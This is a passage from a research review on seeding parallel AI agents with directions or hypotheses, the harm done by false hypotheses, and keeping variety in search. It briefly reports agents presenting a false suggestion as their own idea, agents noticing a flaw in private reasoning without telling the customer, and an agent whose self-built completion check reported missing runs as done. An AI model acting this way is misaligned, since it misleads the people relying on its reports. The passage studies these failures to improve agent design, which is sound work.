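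There is some evidence that agents miss better methods when they converge on one approach. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When the researchers rejected every proposal that another model did not rate as surprising enough, the best score rose from 23% to 34%. On power seeking, the best score was 41% with or without this rule. Each result comes from a single run, and the same work also reports an ordinary sycophancy score as high as 29.4%, so the gain may be smaller than it looks. The more surprising sycophancy method also did worse than the ordinary one in open-ended conversations, which the agents had not optimised for.

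Repeating the April experiment with several teams per condition would show whether its result holds, but it would be expensive. The team with directions cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees. At that price, seven teams with directions and seven without would cost about $250,000.

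## How specific should a seed be, and who should write it?

While developing their team of research agents, Wen and colleagues also tried replacing the vague directions with specific research ideas from a large pool that Claude had written in advance. The agents made much less progress with these ideas.

Wen and colleagues give two reasons. First, the ideas clustered in a few areas, much as the undirected agents' ideas had, and extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the clustering but did not remove it. Second, many ideas sounded good but failed in practice, and agents that had committed to one wasted compute that they would otherwise have redirected after the first bad results. Early choices can also persist. In *Fork-and-Flush*, eight agents working separately on one research task settled into five groups of similar solutions and stayed there.

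Wen and colleagues call these results preliminary because they come from development runs, not a full-scale test. The comparison also changed both how specific the seeds were and who wrote them. The researchers supplied the vague directions, while Claude wrote the specific ideas, so a more varied list of specific ideas might have done better.

A specific seed does harm when the agent sticks with it after it fails. Suppose a direction contains ten ideas, and only one of them works. An agent that must stick with one idea, picked at random, has a 10% chance of success. An agent that has time to test four, and can see which ones fail, has a 40% chance. If that second agent starts from a specific idea but drops it as soon as it fails, its chance is still 40%.

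Specific seeds work better when agents can't tell whether an idea works. Suppose a vague direction covers ten ideas, one of which is right, and ten agents each pick one at random. There is a 65% chance that at least one agent picks the right idea, and less if they share a favourite. Giving each agent a different idea guarantees that one of them gets the right one.

### When a precise hint helps

The maths results fit this pattern. A model answering a maths problem gets no outside sign that its approach is failing. In Labiad and colleagues' tests, concepts written for each problem helped far more than generic hints.

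In *GRACE* (Picariello, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026), agents answer questions about a table of data by writing and running Python. If a judging model rejects every answer in a round, each agent tries again with a critique of its own attempt. The critique cites real column names and states what to fix. Allowing one agent up to four retries raised accuracy from 39.0% to 66.7% on 246 questions. The critiques may account for only part of the gain, because a retry also gives the agent another chance, a higher temperature and an instruction to add a new check to its code.

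These agents get some feedback from running their programs, since they can see when one crashes. But a program can run without crashing even if the agent misread the question, and Picariello and colleagues think misreadings cause most of the remaining errors.

A reasonable rule, then, is to give vague directions to agents that receive feedback they can act on, and precise hints to those that do not. This is a conjecture, since none of these experiments varied both the feedback and the precision of the seed. How long a test takes probably matters too. A training run in Wen and colleagues' experiment took up to two hours, whereas an agent may be able to rule out a suspected line of code in a minute.

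Another explanation is that the precise hints that helped were more likely to be right. The critiques followed a failed attempt, and Labiad and colleagues had trained a model to write concepts that worked, but Claude's research ideas had no such evidence behind them.

### Five directions from one planning call

A model can also write vague directions itself. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (Ibrahim, Azad and Baten, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on twelve creative prompts. Four prompts asked for an eight-sentence story, five for an unusual use of an object such as a shoe, and three for a slogan. The researchers collected 150 outputs for each combination of model, prompt and method.

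In the planning method, one call asks the model for exactly five broad directions. The prompt asks for distinctions that split the possible answers into groups of similar size, and rules out directions that are based on wording or tone or that name a particular answer. The software then requests 30 outputs in each direction, all in parallel.

Ibrahim and colleagues compared this with independent sampling and with methods that first generate 150 outputs, then show the model some of them and ask for new ones. They also tested an instruction to make each response "stand out from other responses that might be generated". The table shows how much each method increased the average embedding distance between two outputs, compared with independent sampling.

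| Method | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to stand out | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Five directions and the instruction | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Best method that shows outputs from other attempts | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

The five directions matched or beat the more elaborate methods and used far fewer tokens. With GPT-5.4, they used 1.6 times as many tokens as independent sampling, while the best method that showed earlier outputs used 3.7 times as many. Most of the extra 0.6 probably comes from repeating the direction in all 150 prompts. These extra tokens are noticeable when each output is a six-word slogan, but they would hardly matter for an agent that works for hours.

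Automatic quality scores also rose. Five directions combined with the instruction gave the largest gain for Claude, and showing earlier outputs gave the largest for the other two models. However, slogans score higher when they contain phrases that few others do, so their quality score partly measures variety. When the researchers left slogans out, the five directions no longer reliably improved quality on their own, but they still did when combined with the instruction.

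Dividing the outputs among five directions did less to prevent near-repeats within a direction than showing the model earlier outputs, which produced the largest average distance between an output and its closest neighbour.

Stories and slogans have no correct answer, so this experiment did not test whether a set of directions would include the right one. The planning prompt also excluded specific directions, so the results can't show whether broad ones are better. They do suggest why Claude's pool of research ideas clustered. A model that lists ideas one after another can keep returning to the same area, but having to divide up the possibilities first forces it to move beyond that area.

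### Roles

In earlier tests, roles such as "innovator" barely changed the Python programs a model wrote, but they can have a much larger effect on product ideas. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, had 99 people and 99 separate GPT-4o sessions each propose ten fitness products, one at a time. A model then sorted every idea by health goal, psychological need and product type, which allows 810 combinations.

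The researchers avoided embeddings because embedding similarity was higher between a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope (0.71) than between two people's nearly identical suggestions about eating fruit (0.37). The same weakness affects the distances in Ibrahim and colleagues' study.

| Source of the 990 ideas | Distinct combinations |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without a role | 89 |
| GPT-4o without a role, temperature raised from 1.0 to 1.5 | 97 |
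| GPT-4o as creative fitness entrepreneurs | 164 |
| GPT-4o as ordinary people | 208 |
| People | 208 |

Raising the temperature added only eight combinations, and at 2.0 the output was often too garbled to sort. The ordinary roles, such as "a retired politician who has successfully campaigned for library funding", were sampled at random from a public collection. They beat the entrepreneurs, whom Deng and colleagues had chosen for their creativity. The researchers' explanation is that a role works by making the model draw on a different area of its knowledge, and that famous innovators lead it to similar areas.

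This may also explain why roles do so little for short programming exercises. An agent told to be an innovator knows the same ways to sort a list as one told to be a perfectionist, whereas a retired politician and a software engineer want different things from a fitness product. Deng and colleagues measured only the variety of the ideas, not their quality, so the ordinary roles may have produced many poor ones.

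A role that separates attempts can also make each one narrower. With ordinary roles, each further idea in a session added an average of 0.88 new categories, compared with 1.02 without a role. Asking the model to list ten short titles, revise them to be more different and only then write them out reduced this narrowing. With this procedure and ordinary roles, 83 sessions produced 240 combinations, while 83 people produced 196.

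The tendency to start in the same place appears worse in a newer model. In groups of ten, first ideas covered an average of 14.3 categories for people, 8.7 for GPT-4o and 4.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ten ideas with the same goal, need and product type would cover three categories. The entrepreneurs also varied GPT-5.6 Sol's first ideas about as well as ordinary people did.

Deng and colleagues recommend judging a set of roles by how much the first ideas differ. A developer could test any set of seeds similarly by running only the first step or two of each attempt. If two seeds lead agents to open the same files, one is probably redundant.

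### Constraints

A constraint rules out some directions for an attempt, and it matters whether every attempt gets the same one. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' methods, all 150 attempts received the same three earlier outputs and had to differ from them. In another group of methods, each attempt received its own earlier output, in some cases with one or two from other attempts.

The researchers then counted how many outputs each method needed to cover as many kinds of answer, as evenly, as 150 independent outputs. The method with shared examples needed 23.6 on average, more than the 17.9 needed with the plain instruction to stand out. Five directions needed 7.4, and the methods with separate examples needed 6.6 to 7.2.

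Giving every agent the same constraint steers them all away from one area, but they may all move to the next most obvious one. If all ten ZooKeeper agents receive the line "Do not look for the cause in the election code", most of them may turn to synchronisation. Agents therefore need different constraints, and choosing good ones usually requires an earlier round of attempts.

### Different models

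Running several different models gives variety without any seeds. In *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents*, mixing models helped on GAIA even with only two attempts. Replacing one of two GPT-4.1 attempts with one by the weaker Claude 3.5 raised coverage from 60.5% to 64.2%.

On the 26 hardest questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 together solved 8, while two attempts by GPT-4.1 solved 11. This difference may be chance, since four attempts by GPT-4.1 solved only 9, though it could also be that Claude 3.5 was a weak partner.

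Different models still tend to produce similar ideas. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compares AI-generated research ideas with human papers from the same areas. On its measure of breadth, AI ideas averaged 0.554 and human papers 0.599. Breadth between ideas from different models was 0.570, only about a third of the way from the AI average to the human one.

Another option is to train the agents to differ. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) describes training several variants of one model together, each with its own small set of added weights, and dividing the attempts among them. On four reasoning tasks, the variants reached higher coverage than a single trained model with the same number of attempts. This method requires access to the model's weights, which users of most leading models do not have.

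### Can people write better seeds?

Models seem able to name the directions that human researchers would choose. *IdeaTaste* (2026) reports that AI agents take up the same directions as human papers but propose different ideas within them. The agents match the papers' problems and motivations many times more often than the papers' approaches. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because an approach is more specific than a problem, and human papers also match one another less often on approaches.

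This suggests leaving the broad directions to a model and asking people for particular approaches. But Chen and colleagues found no benefit from giving agents particular approaches from experienced researchers. Those approaches may not have led the agents to anything new. Judging models rated the novelty of the human ideas at 36 out of 100 for sycophancy and 41 for power seeking, and the agents' own best methods at 39 and 42.

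Human seeds are also expensive. Chen and colleagues paid researchers $150 an hour for up to eight hours per idea. An idea could therefore cost up to $1,200, which would cover the model fees for about 300 hours of agent work.

People are probably most useful for writing seeds when they know something that is not in the prompt. An engineer who remembers that a recent change made restarts faster by keeping data in memory could write a very good seed for the ZooKeeper bug in a minute.

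### A working design

GRACE combines fixed roles with an agent that has none. The first agent receives no extra text, so the model's usual answer is always among the candidates. Every other agent receives one of four short preambles, which tell it to do one of the following:

- use only the columns listed in the table's description and write the shortest code that answers the question
- check for missing values, wrong data types and empty groups
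- draw every relevant chart and keep individual rows instead of summarising early
- do literally what the question asks, with no extra processing

If the judging model rejects all the answers, the preambles rotate by one place, so each agent tries again with a different one. The temperature also rises from 0.65 to 1.0.

The preambles are the same for every question, so nobody has to write new ones each time. They are also more concrete than a role like "innovator", because they affect choices that can change the answer, such as what to do with missing values. Some will be useless for a given question. For example, an instruction to draw charts is unlikely to help an agent find a median.

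Without retries, accuracy rose from 39.0% with one agent to 56.1% with two and 61.8% with four. Picariello and colleagues did not test the same number of agents without preambles, so extra attempts alone could explain the gain. The highest accuracy was 70.7%, with two agents and up to four retries.

### A seed set for the ZooKeeper bug

For the ZooKeeper bug, a team could ask a model for four broad parts of the system's behaviour where the fault might lie, and tell it not to name a particular fault. The left column shows what the model might write, and the right column gives a specific version of each seed.

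| Vague direction | Specific hypothesis |
|---|---|
| "Start with how the servers choose a leader." | "The election may pick a server with out-of-date data. Check how it compares the servers' latest writes." |
| "Start with how the servers copy data to one another." | "When server C rejoins, the leader may not make it delete the write that A and B lack. Check how the leader compares their histories." |
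| "Start with what a server saves to disk and reads back." | "Server C may replay a write that the majority never accepted. Check which log entries it applies after a restart." |
| "Start with what a server keeps in memory when it stops and restarts." | "Shutdown may leave an old copy of the database in memory. Check whether every way of shutting down clears it." |

With ten agents, the team could assign two to each row and leave two unseeded. Each seeded agent would also receive the line "Treat this as a starting point, and look elsewhere if the evidence points away from it."

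The bug report gives little reason to think of the fourth hypothesis, which is the correct one. The fourth vague direction is easier to think of, because the writer only has to list the places where a server holds data and doesn't have to suspect the shutdown code. An agent that starts from that direction still has to find the fault, but it has a good chance if it can restart the servers and see what happens.

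If the agents can only read the code, specific hypotheses would probably work better, and the team should write several for each row. The row about disks, for example, could also include the hypothesis that a snapshot misses the most recent writes.

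## What does a false hypothesis cost the agent that receives it?

A false hypothesis can halve an agent's success rate or make no measurable difference. The effect depends largely on the model and on whether the agent can run a test that exposes the mistake. Since most agents in a seeded group start with a false hypothesis, the size of this effect largely determines whether seeding is worthwhile.

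### Wrong suggestions on six benchmarks

The broadest evidence comes from XYEval, in which Wu and colleagues at Google DeepMind (not the team that tested mixed temperatures) added bad advice to existing tasks. It is named after the "XY problem", in which someone asks for help with an attempted solution, X, instead of the real problem, Y.

For five of the six benchmarks, a model wrote the advice after receiving the task and the correct answer. The advice had to be plausible but lead to failure if followed. Every suggestion had to begin with "I think" and could not include words such as "maybe" or "probably". For the sixth benchmark, a simulation of customer service, experts wrote rules for choosing the advice. One simulated customer believes that an upgrade to business class will solve the problem.

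In a typical example, the username checks in Django, a program for building websites, wrongly accepted a line break at the end of a name. The false suggestion was to strip the line break in the login forms, because the checks were "working as designed".

The table shows each model's score without and with the suggestion, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
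|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 89.2 → 79.2 | 89.1 → 68.8 | 88.8 → 65.8 | 85.6 → 53.8 | 91.4 → 67.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 90.0 → 75.5 | 80.5 → 64.0 | 77.2 → 68.8 | 78.0 → 70.8 | 79.8 → 71.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro (larger code changes) | 71.0 → 59.5 | 57.5 → 48.0 | 53.8 → 37.2 | 53.8 → 42.8 | 61.5 → 63.0 |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 67.9 → 61.7 | 76.5 → 58.0 | 67.4 → 36.0 | 68.5 → 44.9 | 67.4 → 53.9 |
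| HLE (expert questions) | 45.5 → 41.6 | 45.4 → 38.2 | 46.8 → 41.5 | 43.6 → 38.5 | 51.8 → 48.5 |
| MCP-Atlas (research with many tools) | 80.0 → 75.2 | 77.8 → 61.8 | 79.6 → 58.8 | 83.0 → 68.1 | 66.9 → 55.0 |

Scores fell in 29 of the 30 comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8 had the smallest loss on three of the six benchmarks, but on SWE-bench Verified it lost 14.5 points, more than any Gemini model. The comparison between models is inexact because on Terminal-Bench each Gemini model received suggestions it wrote itself, while Claude and GPT received suggestions from Gemini 3.5 Flash.

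The only score that rose was Gemini 3.7 Flash's on SWE-bench Pro, where it solved three more tasks out of 200. Wu and colleagues think the suggestion prompted the agent to explore, but a change this small could just as well be due to chance.

A false hypothesis can spoil many attempts while lowering the average score only slightly. Claude Opus 4.8 lost only six points on Terminal-Bench when given a false suggestion, yet it failed a quarter of the tasks that it had solved without one. It made up most of the loss by solving about a third of the tasks that it had previously failed. Some results would change between any two runs, so the number of attempts that the suggestion spoiled lies somewhere between the net loss and the number of newly failed tasks.

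### Why agents follow bad advice

Wu and colleagues used a model to label when agents accepted or rejected the advice. In failed runs, agents usually accepted it early. In successful runs, they either objected at once or came to disagree as tool results arrived. Misled agents took about as many turns as the others, so a developer cannot identify them by looking for unusually long runs.

Deference to the user seems to explain few of the acceptances. Depending on the model, 54% to 89% of them involved treating the suggestion as fact without examining it, and only 2% to 10% involved appealing to the user's authority. An agent might therefore accept a starting hypothesis just as readily when nobody presents it as a user's opinion. But a written trace may not show why a model accepted a suggestion, and training to please users could influence the model even if the trace never mentions them.

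On SWE-bench Verified, the researchers also ordered two Gemini models to follow the false suggestions exactly. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 50.2% of the tasks, and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 60.6%. The damage was limited because the models could run the code and see that the suggested change did not work.

### Why a wrong seed may do less harm

XYEval probably overstates the harm an ordinary wrong seed does. The writer of each suggestion knew the right answer and steered away from it. A team that lists possible causes without knowing the real one will sometimes write a wrong hypothesis that still leads the agent close to the fault. The suggestions were also confident opinions, whereas a team can word its seeds tentatively.

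But tentative wording does not make a seed safe for every model. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave agents questions about invented people and events, eight tool calls, and a small set of short documents with evidence for both a right answer and a wrong one. In one condition, the question came with a line such as "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure" and a request to check.

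When the suggested answer was wrong, three Claude models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) showed no detectable loss of accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 15 points, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 each lost about 21, and Qwen3-Next lost 34. The largest losses were 42 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.5 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

The models failed at different stages. GPT-5.6 Luna tended to search for the suggested name, and the keyword search tool returned documents that contained it. As a result, Luna found evidence for the right answer 55.5 percentage points less often. Sol's losses had a similar source, since it never gave the wrong answer in the 66 runs where it opened a document supporting the right one. A better search tool might have protected both models. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened evidence for the right answer but still gave the suggested one in 45% of those runs, though this measure can also count a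 mere mention of the suggested name.

This is the closest available test of a wrong seed, but it is a severe one, because the seed named a complete answer and the agents could find real documents that supported it. A seed such as "Start with how the servers choose a leader" gives an agent much less to confirm. Xiao and Yu did not test a confident version of the same line, so we can't tell from their results how much the tentative wording helped.

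### Wrong starts in a model's own reasoning

*ParaThinker* (Wen, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested how a false start affects a model's final answer, using a small reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters and the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. The researchers cut off the model's failed attempts after 100 to 1,600 tokens and had it continue from each opening 16 times. The longer the failed opening, the lower the final accuracy.

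They call this "tunnel vision" and conclude that early tokens lock a model into a poor line of reasoning. The trend fits that explanation, but the test did not include equally long openings from successful attempts, so it is hard to know how much of the fall came from mistakes in the text. The first 100 tokens of a failed attempt may do little more than restate the problem.

Larger models recover well from a single bad step. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They stopped each model at five points in a correct solution, replaced or added a step, and sampled eight continuations. The changes included a wrong deduction, a made-up mathematical fact and the start of an unrelated line of thought. They counted a model as recovered if at least five of the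 eight continuations reached the right answer.

In most conditions the models recovered on nearly every problem. After one false claim about multiplying by nine, a model continued, "Wait, no, that's not quite right." Early changes did more damage than late ones, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model always did worst. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps interspersed with some of their own reasoning.

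Recovery depended more on which model continued the solution than on the text it was given. QwQ-32B recovered on 97% of problems when it continued a disrupted solution from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, while the smaller model recovered on only 67% when it continued one from QwQ-32B.

Recovering from a wrong deduction made the reasoning 9% to 32% longer for eight of the nine models. The ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much, but it also did so after a harmless added step, so the error was not the cause.

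The two experiments used different kinds of problems, which helps reconcile their results. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had solved, so each model was capable of finding a right method. The openings in *ParaThinker* came from failures on competition problems. Developers have most to gain from seeds on problems that the model usually fails, and a seed comes at the start, where a mistake does the most harm. *ParaThinker* is closer to those conditions, but its model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and most developers use far stronger ones.

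Neither experiment tests a plausible false hypothesis. A model can refute an invented rule of arithmetic by thinking about it, but an agent has to inspect the system to find out that "the election code is at fault" is wrong.

### How often do agents correct a wrong belief?

Agents that get clear feedback from their surroundings correct many of their mistakes. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) examined records of AI agents playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals the player must discover. In 119 successful runs, the agents accepted 593 wrong conclusions about how a game worked and later corrected 451 of them, or 76%. They won without ever correcting the other 142, so a false belief does not always keep an agent from succeeding.

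Leaving out failed runs probably changes little, because these agents won nearly every game. A bigger limit on the comparison is that the agents had reached the wrong conclusions themselves, and the games immediately showed the effect of every move. The software around the models also helped. One of the three systems turns the agent's beliefs about a game into a runnable program, and another tests the agent's beliefs against recorded moves.

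The Box Task is closer to seeding because the models received a false rule from outside. *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adapted the task from a study of children. The player has to open five boxes with 13 keys and is first told that each key opens the box of the same colour, but the true rule is that the number on the key must match the number of shapes on the box. The models always tried the colour rule first, whereas 21 of 100 children began with something else. In example runs, GPT-5.2 then dropped the colour rule and found the true one, while DeepSeek V3.2 never found the true rule, even when it could see everything and the keys worked reliably.

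The software asked GPT-5.2 for a revised rule after failures, so the model did not have to decide when to reconsider. Every version of the test also included the false rule, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek would have found the true one unaided.

Studies of longer, less orderly tasks are much less encouraging. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces errors in failed runs. In 68 of these runs (72%), the agent or one of its partners had evidence against the mistaken belief or action before the failure became visible, but the agents acted on it in only seven of the 68. Because the sample includes only failed runs, this figure understates how often agents recover.

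*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) studied both successful and failed runs by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b on scientific tasks, from running simulations to identifying unknown substances. In 68% of the runs, agents ignored some of the evidence they had gathered, and in 26% they revised a belief after it was refuted. Many of the other 74% may have contained no refutation, so the 26% figure doesn't show how often agents held on to refuted beliefs. All three models are well behind those of late 2026.

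### Wasted effort and persuasive mistakes

A false starting hypothesis can harm a group of attempts by wasting the effort of the agent that receives it, or by leading that agent to argue convincingly for something untrue.

The wasted effort stays within one attempt, as long as the agents do not share findings. It adds to dilution, and its size determines how good the right seed must be to make up for the wrong ones. Suppose that one seed in five is right, and that each wrong seed lowers the success rate by the same proportion as the suggestions did on Terminal-Bench. Under the condition derived earlier, seeding raises coverage only if the right seed beats these success rates:

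| Effect of a wrong seed | Unseeded success rate 2% | Unseeded success rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt always fails | 9.6% | 97% |
| Loss like Gemini 3.1 Pro's (47%) | 5.6% | 89% |
| Loss like Claude Opus 4.8's (9%) | 2.7% | 65% |

If an agent resists bad leads as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did, even a slightly helpful starting hypothesis makes up for four false ones on a hard problem. This calculation assumes that the average loss over a benchmark applies equally to every problem, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

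If a false hypothesis leads an agent to a persuasive wrong answer, that answer reaches whoever chooses among the results. A thorough test suite would reject it, but a person reading ten diagnoses may not. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, wrong seeds mostly turned right answers into wrong ones and rarely made the agents say they could not decide. The person would therefore receive a definite answer with no sign that it was wrong.

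The agent's report may also hide where the idea came from. Wu and colleagues found that agents often presented the false suggestion as their own. One agent, told to change a method called "stack", wrote, "My gut feeling is that the issue lies within the stack method itself." A reader might take that for independent support. In their private reasoning on the customer-service tasks, agents often noticed the flaw, but in 23% to 34% of those cases, depending on the model, they did not tell the customer.

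Research agents fail in similar ways even when they aren't given a false hypothesis. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reversed the data behind a known answer. Agents followed the new data in 61% of runs and kept the old answer in 30%, mostly without mentioning a conflict. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes an agent that built its own completion check from an unfinished list of experiments. The check reported that everything was done when four runs were missing.

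These studies scored the agents' work and did not ask people to choose between rival reports, so the size of this second harm is unknown. It could easily be the larger one, because a wasted attempt uses a known amount of compute, while a team that believes a false diagnosis may spend days repairing code that works.

### Warning the agent

The simplest remedy is a general warning. Wu and colleagues told three Gemini models that users may suggest steps based on false beliefs, and instructed the models to evaluate every suggestion critically. On Terminal-Bench, this raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 36.0% to 55.1%, compared with 67.4% without bad advice. Gemini 3.7 Flash recovered completely. On SWE-bench Verified, the warning barely changed the scores, with Gemini 3.1 Pro going from 68.8% to 68.6% and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 70.8% to 72.8%.

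In most cases, naming the false suggestion and telling the agent to ignore it removed nearly all of the loss. This confirms that the suggestions caused the loss, but it is no use as a remedy, because anyone who knew which starting hypothesis was false would not give it to an agent.

A warning could also make agents distrust the one correct seed. Wu and colleagues tested the warning only with false suggestions, so they could not have detected this effect.

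### Asking for a test that could refute the seed

Agents often look for evidence that fits a hypothesis, but that evidence may fit rival hypotheses equally well. Suppose a problem has five possible causes, each with a 20% chance of being the real one. If a test for one of them comes out positive 95% of the time when it is the real cause and 80% of the time when it is not, a positive result raises its chance only to 23%. If the test came out positive just 5% of the time when it is not the real cause, a positive result would raise its chance to 83%.

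*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this remedy with a game from a 1960 psychology experiment. The player sees three numbers that obey a hidden rule, proposes other triples and learns whether each one obeys it. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6 and suspects "even numbers" learns little from trying 8, 10, 12. Trying 1, 3, 5 is better, because a "yes" would rule out the guess. Language models mostly proposed triples that fitted their current guess.

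The researchers tried two instructions. The first was to build a triple that was the opposite of the last one in some respect. The second was to keep track of two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that do not. Averaged over both instructions, the share of rules found by six models that reason before answering rose from 42% to 56%. For five set-ups without such reasoning, the first instruction raised the average from 19% to 25%, but the second lowered it to 13%. The models came up with their own guesses, so the result may not carry over fully to hypotheses that someone else supplies.

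Xiao and Yu tested supplied hypotheses and told agents to "explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis" before answering. Accuracy rose by 23 points for Qwen3-Next and by 30 for GLM-5, and both GPT-5.6 models also improved. MiniMax M2.5 opened more opposing evidence, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. GLM-5 gained more accuracy than it had lost from the false seed, so the instruction probably helps with more than bad seeds. A fair comparison would therefore also give the instruction to unseeded agents.

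Asking agents to open a source for each candidate answer helped Qwen3-Next less, barely changing its accuracy. An agent told to read both sides can still search mainly for one of them.

### Permission to drop the seed, and a rule for when

A seed can also include a line telling the agent that it may abandon the hypothesis, but none of these experiments compares the same seed with and without such a line. The opposite instruction, ordering Gemini 3.1 Pro to follow false suggestions, lowered its SWE-bench Verified score by a further 18.6 points. Permission to abandon the seed may not raise scores as much, because an agent without orders can already change its mind.

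A stopping rule goes further by making the agent drop the seed after a set number of steps without support. This is also untested, but Xiao and Yu give a reason to use one. They gave agents a record of ten searches along a dead end and measured how often the agents then switched to a productive line of search. Qwen3-Next switched in 100% of runs with no record, 87% after an equally long record of irrelevant searches, and 23.5% after the dead end. Seven other models switched 4 to 17 percentage points less often after the dead end than after the irrelevant record, and one was unaffected.

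Describing the record as the agent's own work or as another assistant's made no detectable difference, so handing the transcript to a second agent would probably not help. A safer design would end the attempt and start a new one without the failed searches in its context.

A rule that only changes the agent's next step may not be enough either. In the failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, new plans typically still relied on the belief that had caused the problem, and the problem came back in another form. *When to Intervene?* (2026) finds that agents that fully recover from an error complete more tasks, while agents that partly recover do about as well as those that do not recover at all.

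Dropping a seed too early can reduce coverage. In the earlier examples with ten agents and five seeds, suppose a rule for dropping seeds lets agents with wrong seeds do nearly as well as unseeded ones. Each of these agents' chance of success rises from 10% to 40% on the easy problem and from zero to 1.5% on the hard one. Coverage then rises from 93% to 99.7% on the easy problem, but only from 75% to 78% on the hard one. If the rule also makes agents drop the right seed too soon, which lowers their success rate from 50% to 30%, coverage on the hard problem falls to 57%. On hard problems, where seeds are most useful, the rule should require evidence against the seed, not just a lack of progress.

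The agent can keep a record of what happened to its hypothesis to protect the person choosing. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a system in which an agent notes how likely each hypothesis seems at first, links every change of belief to a piece of evidence and ends with a verdict of supported, refuted or dormant. The hypotheses that the agent later refuted had at first seemed about as likely as those it later supported. No one has tested whether such records lead to better choices.

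For the ZooKeeper bug, a seed that combines these ideas might read: "One possible cause is that the election picks a server with outdated data. First check whether a majority of servers ever accepted the missing write. If not, the election correctly ignored the write, so list this cause as ruled out in your report and look elsewhere." An agent with this seed could rule out the election code early, because the write had reached only server C.

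## How is variety kept up when attempts run for many rounds or share findings?

A search that begins from varied starting points often loses that variety. In the August test with 21 teams of research agents, the extra variety from different proposals soon disappeared. One common cause is software that builds each round on the best results so far, which gives most of the later work to whichever approach leads early. Another is that agents that can read one another's results tend to copy the leading approach.

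Developers can make the software keep the best solution of each kind and can limit what agents read. Either measure can stop a search from settling on a poor approach, but both slow it down. In the largest controlled comparison, an elaborate system for preserving variety did worse than much simpler rules.

### How an early leader takes over

Even a small preference for better scores compounds over many rounds. Suppose half of a set of programs use approach A and half use approach B, and the software is 1.2 times as likely to copy an A program into the next round because it scores higher. After n rounds, A programs outnumber B programs by 1.2^n to 1. B's share falls to 14% after 10 rounds and to 2.5% after 20.

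This does no harm if A really is better. But an early score shows only how well the first version of an approach works, and some approaches need several changes before they work well. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, call a problem deceptive when the path to the best solution passes through poor ones. On such problems, a search that always builds on its best result can get stuck.

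### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity search keeps the best solution found of each kind. Mouret and Clune's version, MAP-Elites, works like this:

1. The user chooses a score and a few features, called descriptors, that distinguish one kind of solution from another. For robots, the score might be speed and the features height and weight.
2. The user divides each feature into ranges, which produces a grid of cells.
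3. The software generates some random solutions, places each in the cell that matches its features, and keeps only the best in each cell.
4. It picks a filled cell at random and makes a changed copy of the solution there.
5. It measures the copy's features and score. If the matching cell is empty or holds a worse solution, the copy goes in. Otherwise the software discards it.
6. It repeats the last two steps until the budget runs out.

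A common test problem for language-model search is to pack 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. An easy arrangement, five rows of five equal circles with a tiny one in a gap, totals 2.541. The best programs reach about 2.636.

Suppose the two features are the length of the program and the way it places the circles. Apart from the 2.54, the scores here are invented. After the first few programs, the grid looks like this:

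| | Under 50 lines | 50 to 100 lines | Over 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 2.54 | 2.41 | empty |
| Numerical search | empty | 1.90 | empty |

The software picks the program that scored 1.90. The changed copy has 120 lines and scores 2.20, so it fills an empty cell even though a fixed pattern scores higher. Next, the software picks the 2.54 program, but the copy scores 2.48 and belongs in the same cell, so the software discards it. It then picks the 2.20 program and gets a copy that scores 2.60:

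| | Under 50 lines | 50 to 100 lines | Over 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 2.54 | 2.41 | empty |
| Numerical search | empty | 1.90 | 2.60 |

The 1.90 program was a step toward the best result, but a search that kept only its top program would have discarded it at the start.

*GAE* (2026) defines a common measure of progress, the QD-score, as the sum of the scores in all filled cells. In this example it rises from 6.85 to 9.45. If all scores are positive, it cannot fall, because a new program enters only if it fills an empty cell or scores higher than the one already there.

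The method preserves only the kinds of variety that the features describe. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves algorithms for retrieving documents, uses code length and edit distance from other programs (roughly, how many characters differ) as its features. These are easy to compute but have the same weakness as word overlap. The same algorithm written in two styles can fill two cells, and two different algorithms of similar length may compete for one cell.

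### Do stepping stones matter in practice?

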